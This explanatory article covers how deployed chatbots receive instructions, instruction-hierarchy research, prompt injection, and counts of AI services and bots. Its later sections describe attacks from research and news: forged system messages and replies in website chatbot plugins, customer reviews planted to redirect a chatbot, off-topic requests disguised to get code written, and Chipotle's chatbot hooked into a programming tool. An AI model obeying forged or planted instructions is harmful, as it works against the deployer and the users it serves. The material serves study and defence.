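# The spread of generative AI services and the limits on controlling what chatbots are asked to do

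## How a deployed chatbot receives its instructions

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most new ones run on a large language model, a form of generative AI that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. A bank, school or shop that offers such a chatbot usually rents or downloads a model instead of training one, then adds its own instructions. The people who use the chatbot add theirs, and the text it looks up while it works sometimes contains instructions too.

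Three parties share control of a deployed chatbot. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides how to release it. The deployer, a business or person, builds the model into a product. The provider runs the model on its own machines and answers requests over a network. The developer and provider are often the same company, though cloud firms also run models that others trained. All three can adopt safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring or account bans. How much a safeguard can achieve depends on where the chatbot's instructions come from.

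### One request from start to finish

An imaginary shop sells hiking boots and has a chatbot on its website. A customer asks whether a certain pair is waterproof and whether it is too late to return a pair bought last month.

The developer had finished its work long before the customer typed anything. It first trained a model on a huge body of text, so that the model could continue any passage. It then used example conversations to train the model to answer as an assistant, refuse certain requests and give some instructions more weight than others.

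A shop that deploys a chatbot first writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions on the model's role and limits and is placed before the customer's messages. The shop might instruct the model to discuss only the shop's goods and never to promise a refund after thirty days. The prompt also describes the tools, which are ordinary programs the model can request, such as one that looks up orders and one that pays refunds.

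Next, the shop's software fetches material relevant to the question. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, describes the usual method. Software splits the shop's documents into passages in advance, then picks the passages closest in meaning to the question and inserts them into the prompt. The model does not choose the passages. The prompt now contains the product page for the boots, perhaps with customer reviews, as well as the shop's own rules.

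That answers the question about waterproofing, but to answer the one about the return, the model needs the date of the order. A language model "can only produce text", as Weber puts it, so it cannot look up the date itself. Instead, it writes a line in a fixed format that names the order tool and the order number. The shop's software recognises the format, runs the lookup with the shop's own credentials, and adds the result to the conversation as a new message. The whole conversation then goes through the model again, and this loop can run many times before the model writes a final reply. If the order is twenty days old, the model may reply with a sentence about the returns policy, or it may first call the refund tool, so that the refund is made before the customer gets a reply. A model connected to tools like these is an agent, which can browse, send messages, run code or make payments as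 well as write.

### Everything arrives as one sequence of tokens

The shop's rules, the product page, the question and the order record come from four different places. Before the model processes them, software joins them into one string and splits it into tokens, the words or parts of words that models process and generate and that providers bill for. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Special tokens mark who is speaking. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025) describes the format for the company's downloadable gpt-oss models. A marker opens each message, a header names its role, the content follows, and another marker closes it. The next message follows immediately.

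OpenAI's names for the roles can mislead. Its "developer message" is written by the business that builds on the model and corresponds to the deployer's system prompt, while its "system message" contains OpenAI's own text. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how its models should behave, software outside the model assigns these roles, so a customer cannot turn a question into a system message by calling it one. But inside the model, the role is only a few more tokens in the string, and training alone determines how much weight the model gives them.

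A properly built database query keeps commands apart from data, so the database engine can never run the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token, so the risk of prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection did for databases. The telephone network once had a similar weakness because callers' voices and the network's control signals travelled on the same line, and whistling could operate the switch. A 1980s standard fixed this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts.

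Nobody has built a channel for language models that keeps instructions separate from data, and it is not obvious which messages should go through it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same email can be an instruction or data, depending on its context. For example, a chatbot's answer should take into account a returns page that tells customers to attach a photograph of the damage, but not a customer review that tells the chatbot to approve every refund.

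### The learned ranking of sources

Developers instead train models to rank the sources of their instructions. OpenAI's version puts the company's fixed rules first, followed by its system messages, the deployer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context can override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, relies more on judgment than on rules, but it distinguishes "principals", such as operators and users, whose instructions the model should weigh, from third parties, whose interests count but whose role is not to give instructions.

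*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, defines the ranking of instruction sources formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ the set of replies that the i-th source would accept, counting down from the most trusted. Then Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that overlap contains any reply, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty. Suppose a shop forbids its chatbot to give refunds after thirty days. If a customer asks for an answer in French, the chatbot gives one, because a reply can be in French and still follow the shop's rule. A demand for a refund on day 45 has no effect, because no reply can satisfy both the customer and the shop.

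Trainers use the rule to decide which replies to reward, and the model does not work out these sets when it answers a customer. Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks, each with a trusted instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, that a short program can check. A second model, without guardrails, wrote a conflicting message, tried it on the model in training, and revised it based on the result. The model in training was rewarded for following the trusted instruction. Some tasks counted a needless refusal as a failure, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. Across 16 tests, the average share of prompts on which OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini followed the trusted instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so nearly 12% of the testers' prompts still got through.

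Models learn the ranking of instructions from examples, so they may not follow it in situations the examples don't cover. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that existing training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contained no cases in which one whole goal conflicts with another. Training on such cases made two open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, noticeably better at following the ranking in realistic tasks. Training also covers fewer than five levels of privilege, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), and it is unclear whether models can handle many more. A chatbot that receives messages from suppliers, reviewers, staff and other companies' software may need more levels.

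Models vary widely in how well they follow the ranking. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts, some of them set in a simulated shop where the assistant had to read a product description containing a stray instruction. On average, models followed the deployer's rule over the user's conflicting request in 84.6% of cases, and the user's task over an instruction in a tool result in 69.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, no longer its newest model, scored 100% on the tool-result conflicts, while Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model, scored 5.4%. Detailed warnings in the system prompt raised the average on these conflicts from 63.4% to 76.2%, but did not improve Qwen's score. The perfect score is good evidence that training can greatly improve a model's resistance to such instructions, but it comes from a fixed set of scenarios, and an attacker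 who fails can try something else.

The clearest sign that the ranking of instructions is a habit comes from tests with no attacker. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models pairs of plain, incompatible instructions and changed only how each instruction was delivered, collecting nearly 1.9 million replies. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first 72 to 95% of the time, depending on the model. When each had its own message, they followed the first 23 to 63% of the time. A real barrier would not depend on which instruction came first. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the models followed a policy in the system message less often than the same words in a labelled user message, in all 26 configurations. They almost never mentioned the conflict. Many of these open-weight models were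 small, and the best hosted models may behave better.

Firm limits are possible outside the model. David C advises builders to assume that a model can be fooled and to constrain its actions with conventional software. The shop's refund program can reject any order older than thirty days, whatever the model writes. The deployer has to build that limit, and the developer cannot check that it exists.

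### Attack surface, injection and misuse

A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can send it input or affect what it does. For a chatbot that only talks, the chat box is most of it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, lists the points that are added when a model has tools: the documents it retrieves, the tools themselves, the outside services it connects to, its saved memory, other agents, and the software components it depends on. The boot shop's chatbot has at least three of these, and anyone who can post a review can write to one of them.

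Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions that its deployer or user did not authorise. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name in September 2022. Direct injection means typing the text into the chat, while indirect injection means planting it in material that the model will later read on someone else's behalf. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

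Direct and indirect injections differ in the route the instructions take, but for control it often matters more who wants the outcome. In misuse, the person at the keyboard wants the chatbot to do something it should not, and the harm falls on the deployer or on people outside the conversation. In hijacking, a third party wants it, and the user who asked an innocent question may be the victim. Misuse does not require injection. A customer who gets the boot shop's chatbot to write a school essay may have broken no instruction if the shop never thought to forbid it. A user can also introduce an injection unknowingly by pasting a stranger's document into the chat. The remedies differ because a provider can ban a customer who misuses a model, but the person who wrote a poisoned review may not have an account with the provider.

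### Four ways a model reaches the public

The developer's control over a chatbot's instructions depends on how people access the model. Some use the developer's own app. Others send requests through the developer's API, an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model. Some use a deployer's product, such as the shop's chatbot, which typically calls an API in the background. People can also download the weights (the trained parameters) of an open-weight model and run it on any machine they choose.

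| Route | Training | Terms of use | Filters and monitoring | Account bans | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Full control | Bind each user | Cover whole conversations | Reach the individual user | Possible at any time |
| Developer's API | Full control | Bind the API customer | Cover requests and replies, but not what happens to them afterwards | Reach the API customer | Possible at any time |
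| Deployer's product on a hosted model | Full control | Reach users only through the deployer | Cover what the deployer sends, often without showing who wrote it | Reach the deployer, and with it all its users | Possible, but the deployer can switch models |
| Downloaded weights | Ends at release; others can retrain | A licence at most, with no view of breaches | None | None | None for copies already taken |

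When a chatbot runs on a hosted model, the developer's main loss is that it no longer knows who is asking. According to the OpenAI document, a model reached through the API cannot determine whether there is an end user distinct from the business calling it. Deployers may also send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. OpenAI can add its own system messages to the conversation, sometimes without the deployer's knowledge, and it also has usage policies and monitoring. However, it commits to certain principles, such as transparency about important rules, only in its own consumer products, and only encourages API customers to adopt them. Bans are also imprecise. Closing a boot shop's account shuts off its chatbot for every customer, while the customer who abused it can move on to another shop. Where the deployer rents the model from a cloud firm, that firm may hold the logs and the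 power to ban.

Developers lose nearly all control over how a model is used once its weights are downloaded. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that a hosted service's refusal rules, terms of service and usage logs do not carry over to a local copy. Light retraining can also weaken or remove the refusals that the developer trained in. Whoever runs gpt-oss on their own machines even writes the system message, which ranks above all other instructions and which OpenAI controls on its hosted service.

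This suggests that as services and senders multiply, instructions can reach chatbots by more routes, and each developer has a smaller share of the control over what chatbots do. The senders include bots, which are programs that send requests over the internet without a person making each one. Some bots are crawlers, which collect web pages for search engines or to train models. The claim that each developer's share of control shrinks is plausible but not obviously true. A developer whose hosted model runs the chatbots of thousands of shops can change how they all behave by retraining it once, which is more control than any maker of ordinary shop software has had over its customers' staff. A new route also matters only if models obey the instructions that arrive through it, which the best-trained models may seldom do.

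## How many services and bots there are

There is no worldwide count of chatbots, because a shop can add one to its website without telling anyone. Governments, download sites and security companies count related things, such as services that have filed with a regulator, model files, tools for agents, and requests for web pages. Nobody designed these counts to measure how many chatbots there are or who instructs them, so each needs careful interpretation.

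### China's register of public services

The closest thing to a national count comes from China, where generative AI services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its rules, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a business's product, such as a shop's chatbot, calls a model already on file, the business registers the product with a local office instead.

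The regulator announces new totals every few months. Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) gives the earliest, taken from the regulator's annual report. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the totals for the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025. For 2026, Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* gives the February totals, and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for June. The latest are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

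| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | no figure |
| August 2024 | 188 | no figure |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Local registrations are now growing faster than national filings. There were 330 new registrations and 446 new filings in 2025, compared with 520 registrations and 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026. September and October 2026 alone accounted for 224 of those registrations and 133 of the filings. Registered applications run on models that are already on file, so the trend suggests that more and more products are putting their own instructions into the same models.

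Some of the growth may come from existing services registering late, since a chatbot that had run for a year without registering would be counted as new. In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against AI products that break its rules, including the duty to file, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Huawei added a filing check to its app store. Local offices registered 46 applications in January and February, 68 in May and June, and more than three times as many in September and October.

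The same campaign gives some idea of how much is missing from the register. By early July the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents, while the register held 1,586 entries of both kinds. Some of the 14,000 may have been on the register, because the violations included weak content filtering and missing labels on AI-generated material as well as failure to file. But most cannot have been, unless a great many were copies of a few registered services. The law also may not have required all of them to file.

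The register also leaves out tools that companies and universities use only internally, and everything offered only outside mainland China. It includes things that are not chatbots, such as image generators. Its totals are cumulative, so they may still contain services that have closed. Entries don't show how many people use a service, so a tool with a few hundred users could count the same as ByteDance's Doubao, which Cui gives as an example of a widely used service. Cui reports "registered uses exceeding 600 million" for the 302 services on file at the end of 2024, which probably means registered users.

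### Model files and tool servers

The numbers are much larger on Hugging Face's public site for sharing models. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,669,509 public model repositories, based on a crawl of the site on 28 February 2026. A repository is a folder that holds a model's files and a description. It is not a service, because those files may be run in many products or never be run.

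To study what makes a model popular, Wu and colleagues first excluded repositories less than 180 days old, which made up more than a quarter of the total. They then excluded those smaller than 300 MiB, which were half of the rest, to remove repositories without model files. Of the 967,002 left, only 66,909 had two or more "likes" from users. Downloads are also concentrated. According to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's mid-2026 report, 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads.

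Most repositories are probably variants of other models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 main open language models, from families such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and other people build on these. The variants include fine-tunes, which are models trained further on new examples; adapters, which are small files that change a model's behaviour when loaded alongside it; and quantised copies, which store the parameters less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper machine. Each variant can have its own repository, and one popular model can have quantised copies in several sizes and formats. Hugging Face's report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, with 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day.

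Those two groups make up only about 8% of the 2.96 million repositories in the same report, so they do not prove that variants are the majority. Wu and colleagues do not say what share are variants. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives by a tag that names the parent model, so they miss any copy without the tag. The site also hosts speech recognisers, image classifiers and other models that cannot hold a conversation. The main reason to think most repositories are variants is that few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, while adapting or compressing one is cheap.

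Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand count 2.04 billion downloads of the models they track by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. They define a download as any request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that copies a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one. But they find that downloads follow the same trends as other measures of use, so the growth is probably real.

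The number of repositories may be growing more slowly than before. The first million took more than 1,000 days from March 2022 and the second only 335, according to AI World's *Hugging Face's two million models and counting* (2025). The total nearly doubled in 2025, according to Hugging Face (2026). From January to August 2026 it rose 22%, from 2.43 million to 2.96 million, according to the mid-2026 report.

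Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets a program, called an MCP server, offer its functions to any model. Zhang and colleagues mention more than 10,000 public MCP servers, a round number that does not come from their own count. It excludes the servers that companies run privately for their own staff, and it does not measure how many of the public ones agents use.

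Even with ready-made tools, agents may not be able to do much on ordinary websites. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the company Originality.ai checked more than three million websites for the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard that lets agents shop, and found it on 26.

### Bots in web traffic

Figures on bot traffic come mostly from companies that handle traffic between websites and their visitors. Cloudflare, whose network serves more than 20% of the web, found that bots sent 57.4% of requests for web pages in the week ending 5 June 2026. IAB Australia, an advertising trade body, later gave Cloudflare's figure as 57.5%. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had predicted in March that bots would not overtake people until 2027, according to PPC Land. Imperva, a security company, put automated traffic at 53% of all web traffic in 2025.

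The two figures can't be averaged to find the bots' share of the web, because the companies measured different things. Cloudflare's figure covers requests for pages, and Imperva's covers traffic in general. Suppose ten people and ten crawlers each open one page. Bots then account for half of all page requests. But a person's browser also fetches the pictures, fonts and scripts on the page, perhaps 40 more files, while a crawler may take only the text. If every request counts, the people have sent 410 and the crawlers 10, so bots account for about 2%. The two companies also serve different websites and identify bots in different ways, and one figure covers a week while the other covers a year.

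A ranking by Decodo, a company that sells tools for collecting web data, suggests that estimates of bot traffic depend heavily on what is counted. Decodo combined Cloudflare's data with its own and, as PPC Land reports, put bots at 43.6% of traffic from the United States, 45.0% from Germany and 14.9% from India. Only six of the 60 leading source countries sent more automated requests than human ones. These shares are too low to produce a world figure of 57.4%, so they probably come from a broader count than page requests. The ranking is also flawed, because the shares of world bot traffic it gives for 20 countries add up to 113%. It is more useful as a reminder that bots run in data centres. Singapore and Ireland rank high because they host servers, so a request from either country reveals little about who sent it.

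Cloudflare, Imperva and Decodo also have a commercial interest in reporting that bots are widespread. Cloudflare and Imperva sell websites protection from bots, and Decodo sells services to people who run bots.

### What the bots are doing

Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, presents the June crossover as a milestone for agents. It says "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold for the first time" because more than half of all traffic is now non-human. That wording treats every bot as an agent, but non-human traffic also includes search crawlers, training crawlers and malicious bots that steal content or try out stolen passwords. PPC Land notes that public reports class roughly a third of bot traffic as malicious.

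Cloudflare's breakdown suggests that training is the larger cause. Among crawlers whose purpose the company can identify, 52% of requests in June 2026 were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. Mixed-use crawlers, which gather pages for some combination of search, training and agents, made up over 36%. Everything else made up less than 12%, including search-only crawlers and bots that fetch a page to answer a user's question. PPC Land gives similar figures for early June, with training at 50.6% and search at 10.7%. It describes the training figure as a share of all traffic, but the two figures add up to more than the 57.4% that Cloudflare attributes to all bots, so they must be shares of crawler requests.

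The mixed-use group makes it hard to be sure. Google uses one crawler for both its search engine and its AI features, and Weiss and colleagues complain that website owners cannot tell which purpose a visit serves. Some of that 36% could be work for people waiting for an answer.

Agents may matter more than their share of traffic suggests. A person shopping for a camera might open three or four pages, while an agent can request thousands, so a modest number of users could produce a great deal of traffic. HUMAN Security, a company that detects bots, found that agent traffic grew by about 7,851% during 2025, according to PPC Land. That is nearly an 80-fold increase, while AI traffic as a whole grew by 187%, or slightly less than threefold. If both rates cover the same period, agents made up at most 3.6% of AI traffic at the start, since otherwise they would have ended the year with more traffic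 than all AI bots combined. Training crawlers were still the largest group after this growth.

Akamai (2026), which runs a network similar to Cloudflare's, reports that traffic from agents has fallen in nearly every industry since Cyber Week, the shopping period in late November. This fits poorly with the idea of a steady rise in agents. Akamai attributes the fall to agents giving up on websites that lack precise details, such as whether a pair of skis is in stock in the right size. AI bot traffic as a whole grew by more than 300% after Akamai began tracking it, and training crawlers were the largest group. Traffic from bots that fetch pages for AI answers grew in the third quarter of 2025 but declined in the fourth, when traffic from training crawlers accelerated sharply.

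A simpler explanation for at least part of the fall is that Cyber Week is a peak. Akamai names retail as a main driver of agent traffic, and shopping agents would have less to do in January. Its post looks back at 2025, so it can't be used to explain what happened in June 2026. HUMAN Security reports that agent traffic fell by 4.3% from April to May 2026, just before the crossover. One month is weak evidence of a trend, but the drop makes a sudden surge of agents a less likely cause. Training crawlers probably pushed bots past people, with agents contributing an amount that nobody can separate out while mixed-use crawlers remain common.

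HUMAN Security attributes about 69% of the AI-driven traffic it can identify to OpenAI, 16% to Meta and 11% to Anthropic. This suggests that crawling, at least, is concentrated among a few operators, and these three companies could change the behaviour of nearly all this traffic. The figures depend on recognising each bot, though, and some operators disguise theirs. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing this. PPC Land puts requests from Perplexity's declared crawler at 20 to 25 million a day, and those from an undeclared one at 3 to 6 million.

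### Bots that send prompts

Services, tools and automated traffic have all multiplied, but they affect control over chatbots in different ways. A business that launches a chatbot on someone else's model adds a new system prompt and a new group of users. The doubling of China's local registrations in ten months is therefore more relevant to control than the millions of repositories, even if some registrations were filed late. Training crawlers don't give chatbots instructions when they copy pages, but agents that fetch pages for users pass the text to a model, so agents matter despite their small share of traffic.

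None of these figures includes the bots that send prompts to chatbots. If a program sent a thousand questions to the boot shop's chatbot, Cloudflare's 57.4% would not include them, because they would go to the chat service as messages, not as requests for web pages. A program that calls a developer's API directly might never visit a shop's website.

HUMAN Security comes closest to measuring how often agents use chat windows, because it records which parts of a website they visit. During 2025, 77% of agent activity reached product and search pages, 8.8% account pages, 5% login steps and 2.3% checkouts. The remaining 7% could include chat windows, but the published categories do not show whether it does. Providers can count the requests that reach their models, but they often cannot tell how many come from programs.

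## Chatbots used for tasks they were not set up to do

A shop's chat window gives people and programs access to a general model that can also write software, translate poems and plan dinners. The shop describes the few tasks it wants done in the system prompt, but visitors have repeatedly got the model to do others.

### Why a narrow role leaves a general model

A system prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. Like any earlier text in the conversation, it only changes how likely each possible next token is. An instruction to discuss only hiking boots makes a refusal much more likely when a visitor asks for a computer program. But what the model learned about programming is still in its parameters, and later text in the conversation can make it more likely to write the program.

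Older chatbots limited to scripted answers could not be made to write a program, but they also could not answer questions outside their scripts. Shops rent general models because customers ask things nobody wrote an answer for, such as which American size matches an Italian 43, or what a German care label means. Answering those questions takes arithmetic and translation, so the shop needs the same abilities that a freeloader wants to use. Nik Kale, a member of the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, compares the system prompt to a velvet rope in *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026), an article from the trade publication CIO.com.

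The limits on what a chatbot will do may be easy to get around. The Czech news report *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* (Brejlová) describes a demonstration by Chema Alonso, a vice-president at Cloudflare. Alonso asked a comics shop's chatbot for help with programming, and it refused. He then worked the request into a question about comics, and the chatbot wrote the code. Alonso says this works fairly often, though it depends on the model and the wording.

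The early cases embarrassed companies more than they cost them money. In December 2023 a man got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell him a car for $1. The dealership did not honour the deal, according to CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026), though a business can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. A month later a customer of DPD, a British parcel firm, could not get help with a missing parcel, so he asked the firm's chatbot to write a poem criticising DPD and then to swear. The chatbot did both, and DPD disabled it, according to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026).

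### Chatbot plugins on ordinary websites

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of how most chatbots behave than viral screenshots, which reveal little. It covers 17 plugins, ready-made add-ons that connect a website to a commercial model. Seven were for WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, and ten worked on any site. Kaya and colleagues searched a public archive of web pages and found traces of the plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. Many of the sites belonged to small businesses, but local governments, universities and international airports used the plugins too.

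A trace of a chatbot on a site does not mean that the chatbot works. Kaya and colleagues checked 200 sites by hand and found a working chatbot on 125. The count also leaves out the more expensive systems that larger companies buy, such as Zendesk, which the researchers consider less prone to these weaknesses.

Kaya and colleagues extracted the system prompts of 219 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin, and about 97% of the prompts told the chatbot to turn down questions outside its job. Most owners had copied or lightly edited a template, so few had thought hard about the wording.

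Eight of the plugins stored the conversation insecurely. A model keeps no memory between requests, so software has to resend the earlier messages each time. Keeping that record on a server is safer, but these eight had the visitor's browser send it with each new message and did not check that it was genuine. Visitors control their own browsers, so they could insert replies that the chatbot had never given. In seven of the eight, they could also insert system messages that the shop had never written.

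The learned ranking of sources works only if software labels each message correctly, but these eight plugins let visitors choose the labels. About 8,000 of the websites used one of the plugins in August 2024.

To measure the effect, Kaya and colleagues built a simulated shop that sold water bottles and ran each test ten times on each of 11 models. In one test, a visitor tried to make the chatbot write a computer program. The loosest system prompt made the chatbot a sales agent with no strict limits, a stricter one forbade unrelated tasks, and the strictest specifically forbade programming. In another, the chatbot had a tool for posting notices to the shop's staff, and the visitor tried to make it post a link of the visitor's choosing to the whole company. The table shows how often these attempts succeeded, averaged over the models.

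| Visitor's aim | System prompt | Ordinary message | Forged chatbot reply | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a program written | Loose | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Get a program written | Forbids unrelated tasks | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Get a program written | Forbids programming | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| Misuse the notice tool | Loose | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| Misuse the notice tool | Forbids unrelated tasks | 38% | 67% | 40% |
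| Misuse the notice tool | Forbids programming | 37% | 71% | 60% |

Kaya and colleagues summarize the programming results as 25 to 100% success when a plugin mixed up the roles and 0 to 25% when it kept them apart. The gap is large, but the ranges are approximate. Forged replies averaged only 15% success under the strictest prompt, and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the program for an ordinary visitor in all ten runs under the loosest prompt.

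Stricter prompts stopped ordinary visitors from getting a program written and cut the success of forged messages by about three quarters, but they did not protect the tool. For a shop with such a tool, the choice of model mattered far more than the wording of the system prompt. With ordinary messages, the models misused the tool in 37% of runs on average. Google's three Gemini models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in every run under every prompt, while the other seven models did so in at most two runs out of ten.

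The models, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2024 and 2025 and are no longer the most advanced. Newer models can do much better. In 2026 tests by McCauley and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every stray instruction in a tool result. But those instructions were correctly labelled, so the finding may not apply to forged messages, which carry a false label. Small websites may also be slow to upgrade. Two of the broken chatbots that Kaya and colleagues found had stopped working because the provider had withdrawn their model.

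In October 2024 Kaya and colleagues told the makers of all eight plugins about the forged conversations. By December the most popular plugin kept its records on a server, and its new template forbade programming. The maker of the second most popular plugin said that some customers' set-ups depended on being able to change messages, and only added a warning to its logs. The other six had not fixed the weakness when the paper appeared. Together, the seven unfixed plugins were on about 5,700 of the sites in the April 2025 count, though many of those sites may have had no working chatbot.

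### Customer reviews inside the prompt

Fifteen of the plugins could also copy text from the shop's own website so that the chatbot could answer questions about its products. They copied all the visible text, including what customers had written, which made indirect injection through a posted review possible.

Kaya and colleagues tested real websites without planting anything on them. They picked 100 shops at random, all with working chatbots from the most popular plugin, and found that 36 showed reviews or comments on their product pages. They asked each of those 36 chatbots why a particular customer had complained about a product, and 13 gave details from the reviews. The finding that about 13% of shop sites exposed their chatbots to text from third parties is based on those 13 of the 100 shops.

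Because the sample was only 100, the true share could be anywhere from about 7 to 21% for this plugin alone. It may be higher than measured, because the researchers sent each chatbot at most five questions and several declined to discuss individual customers. An attack on an exposed chatbot would also not necessarily succeed.

The label on the copied text affected how often planted instructions worked. In the simulated shop, a planted comment was meant to make the chatbot look up and recommend a rival brand of bottle. It succeeded in 6 to 13% of runs when the plugin labelled the page as a tool result, and in 28 to 41% when the plugin added it to the end of the system prompt. Seven of the plugins gave copied text the authority of a system message in some way.

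When the plugin added the text to the system prompt, some of the more capable models did worst. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini followed the planted comment in at least seven runs out of ten, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini never did. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to the stronger models being better at following system prompts. If they are right, a better model may not make up for a badly built plugin. Many chatbots also read the wider web, so strangers can plant text in many places besides a shop's own reviews.

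### Amazon, Chipotle and Gap

Large companies have had trouble too. In March 2026 an X user advised people to use Anthropic's Claude for free through Amazon's customer support. Other posts showed Amazon's chatbot writing a short program or giving a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. CX Foundation, which covers customer service, identifies the chatbot as Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Later in March, an analyst showed CX Foundation another example of Rufus going off topic. CIO.com reproduced this kind of misuse in April.

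The Chipotle case is less certain. In March 2026, a widely shared post appeared to show Pepper, the restaurant chain's chatbot, answering a programming question. CX Foundation reported on 24 March that Chipotle had fixed the problem. Two weeks later, a Chipotle spokesperson told CIO.com that the post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code. The spokesperson did not answer questions about what Pepper did use or how the company knew the image was fake.

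In June, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developer Maksim Soltan worked out how the chat window for Pepper, Chipotle's chatbot, communicated with its server. Another developer, Rob Dezendorf, then connected Pepper to OpenCode, a free programming tool, so that requests typed into the tool went to Pepper. Chipotle soon changed the chatbot to stop this.

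Gizmodo describes Pepper as running on Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPsoft. *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quotes the project's own page, which also names Amelia and adds "not Claude, not GPT". It remains unclear which model, if any, wrote the code.

Chipotle's denial is hard to reconcile with later events, because a chatbot that could not write code would have been useless inside a programming tool, and the company would have had little reason to change it. The original image could still be fake even if the chatbot could write code. However, Gizmodo relies largely on Dezendorf and his project's page and does not describe any test of its own. Pepper could probably answer programming questions for at least part of the spring, but the evidence is weaker than for Amazon's chatbot, which journalists tried.

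Dezendorf's project also increased the possible scale of misuse, because a programming tool can send requests for as long as someone is working, rather than the few questions a person might ask as a joke. The project's page invited others to try the same approach with the chatbots of Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia.

Lawyers interviewed by Gizmodo thought that using Pepper this way probably didn't break the main US law against hacking, because the chatbot was open to the public. One compared it to taking too many free cheese samples in a supermarket. Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use, but would struggle to prove much damage. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, said Dezendorf's invitation to copy the method carried more legal risk because it showed intent.

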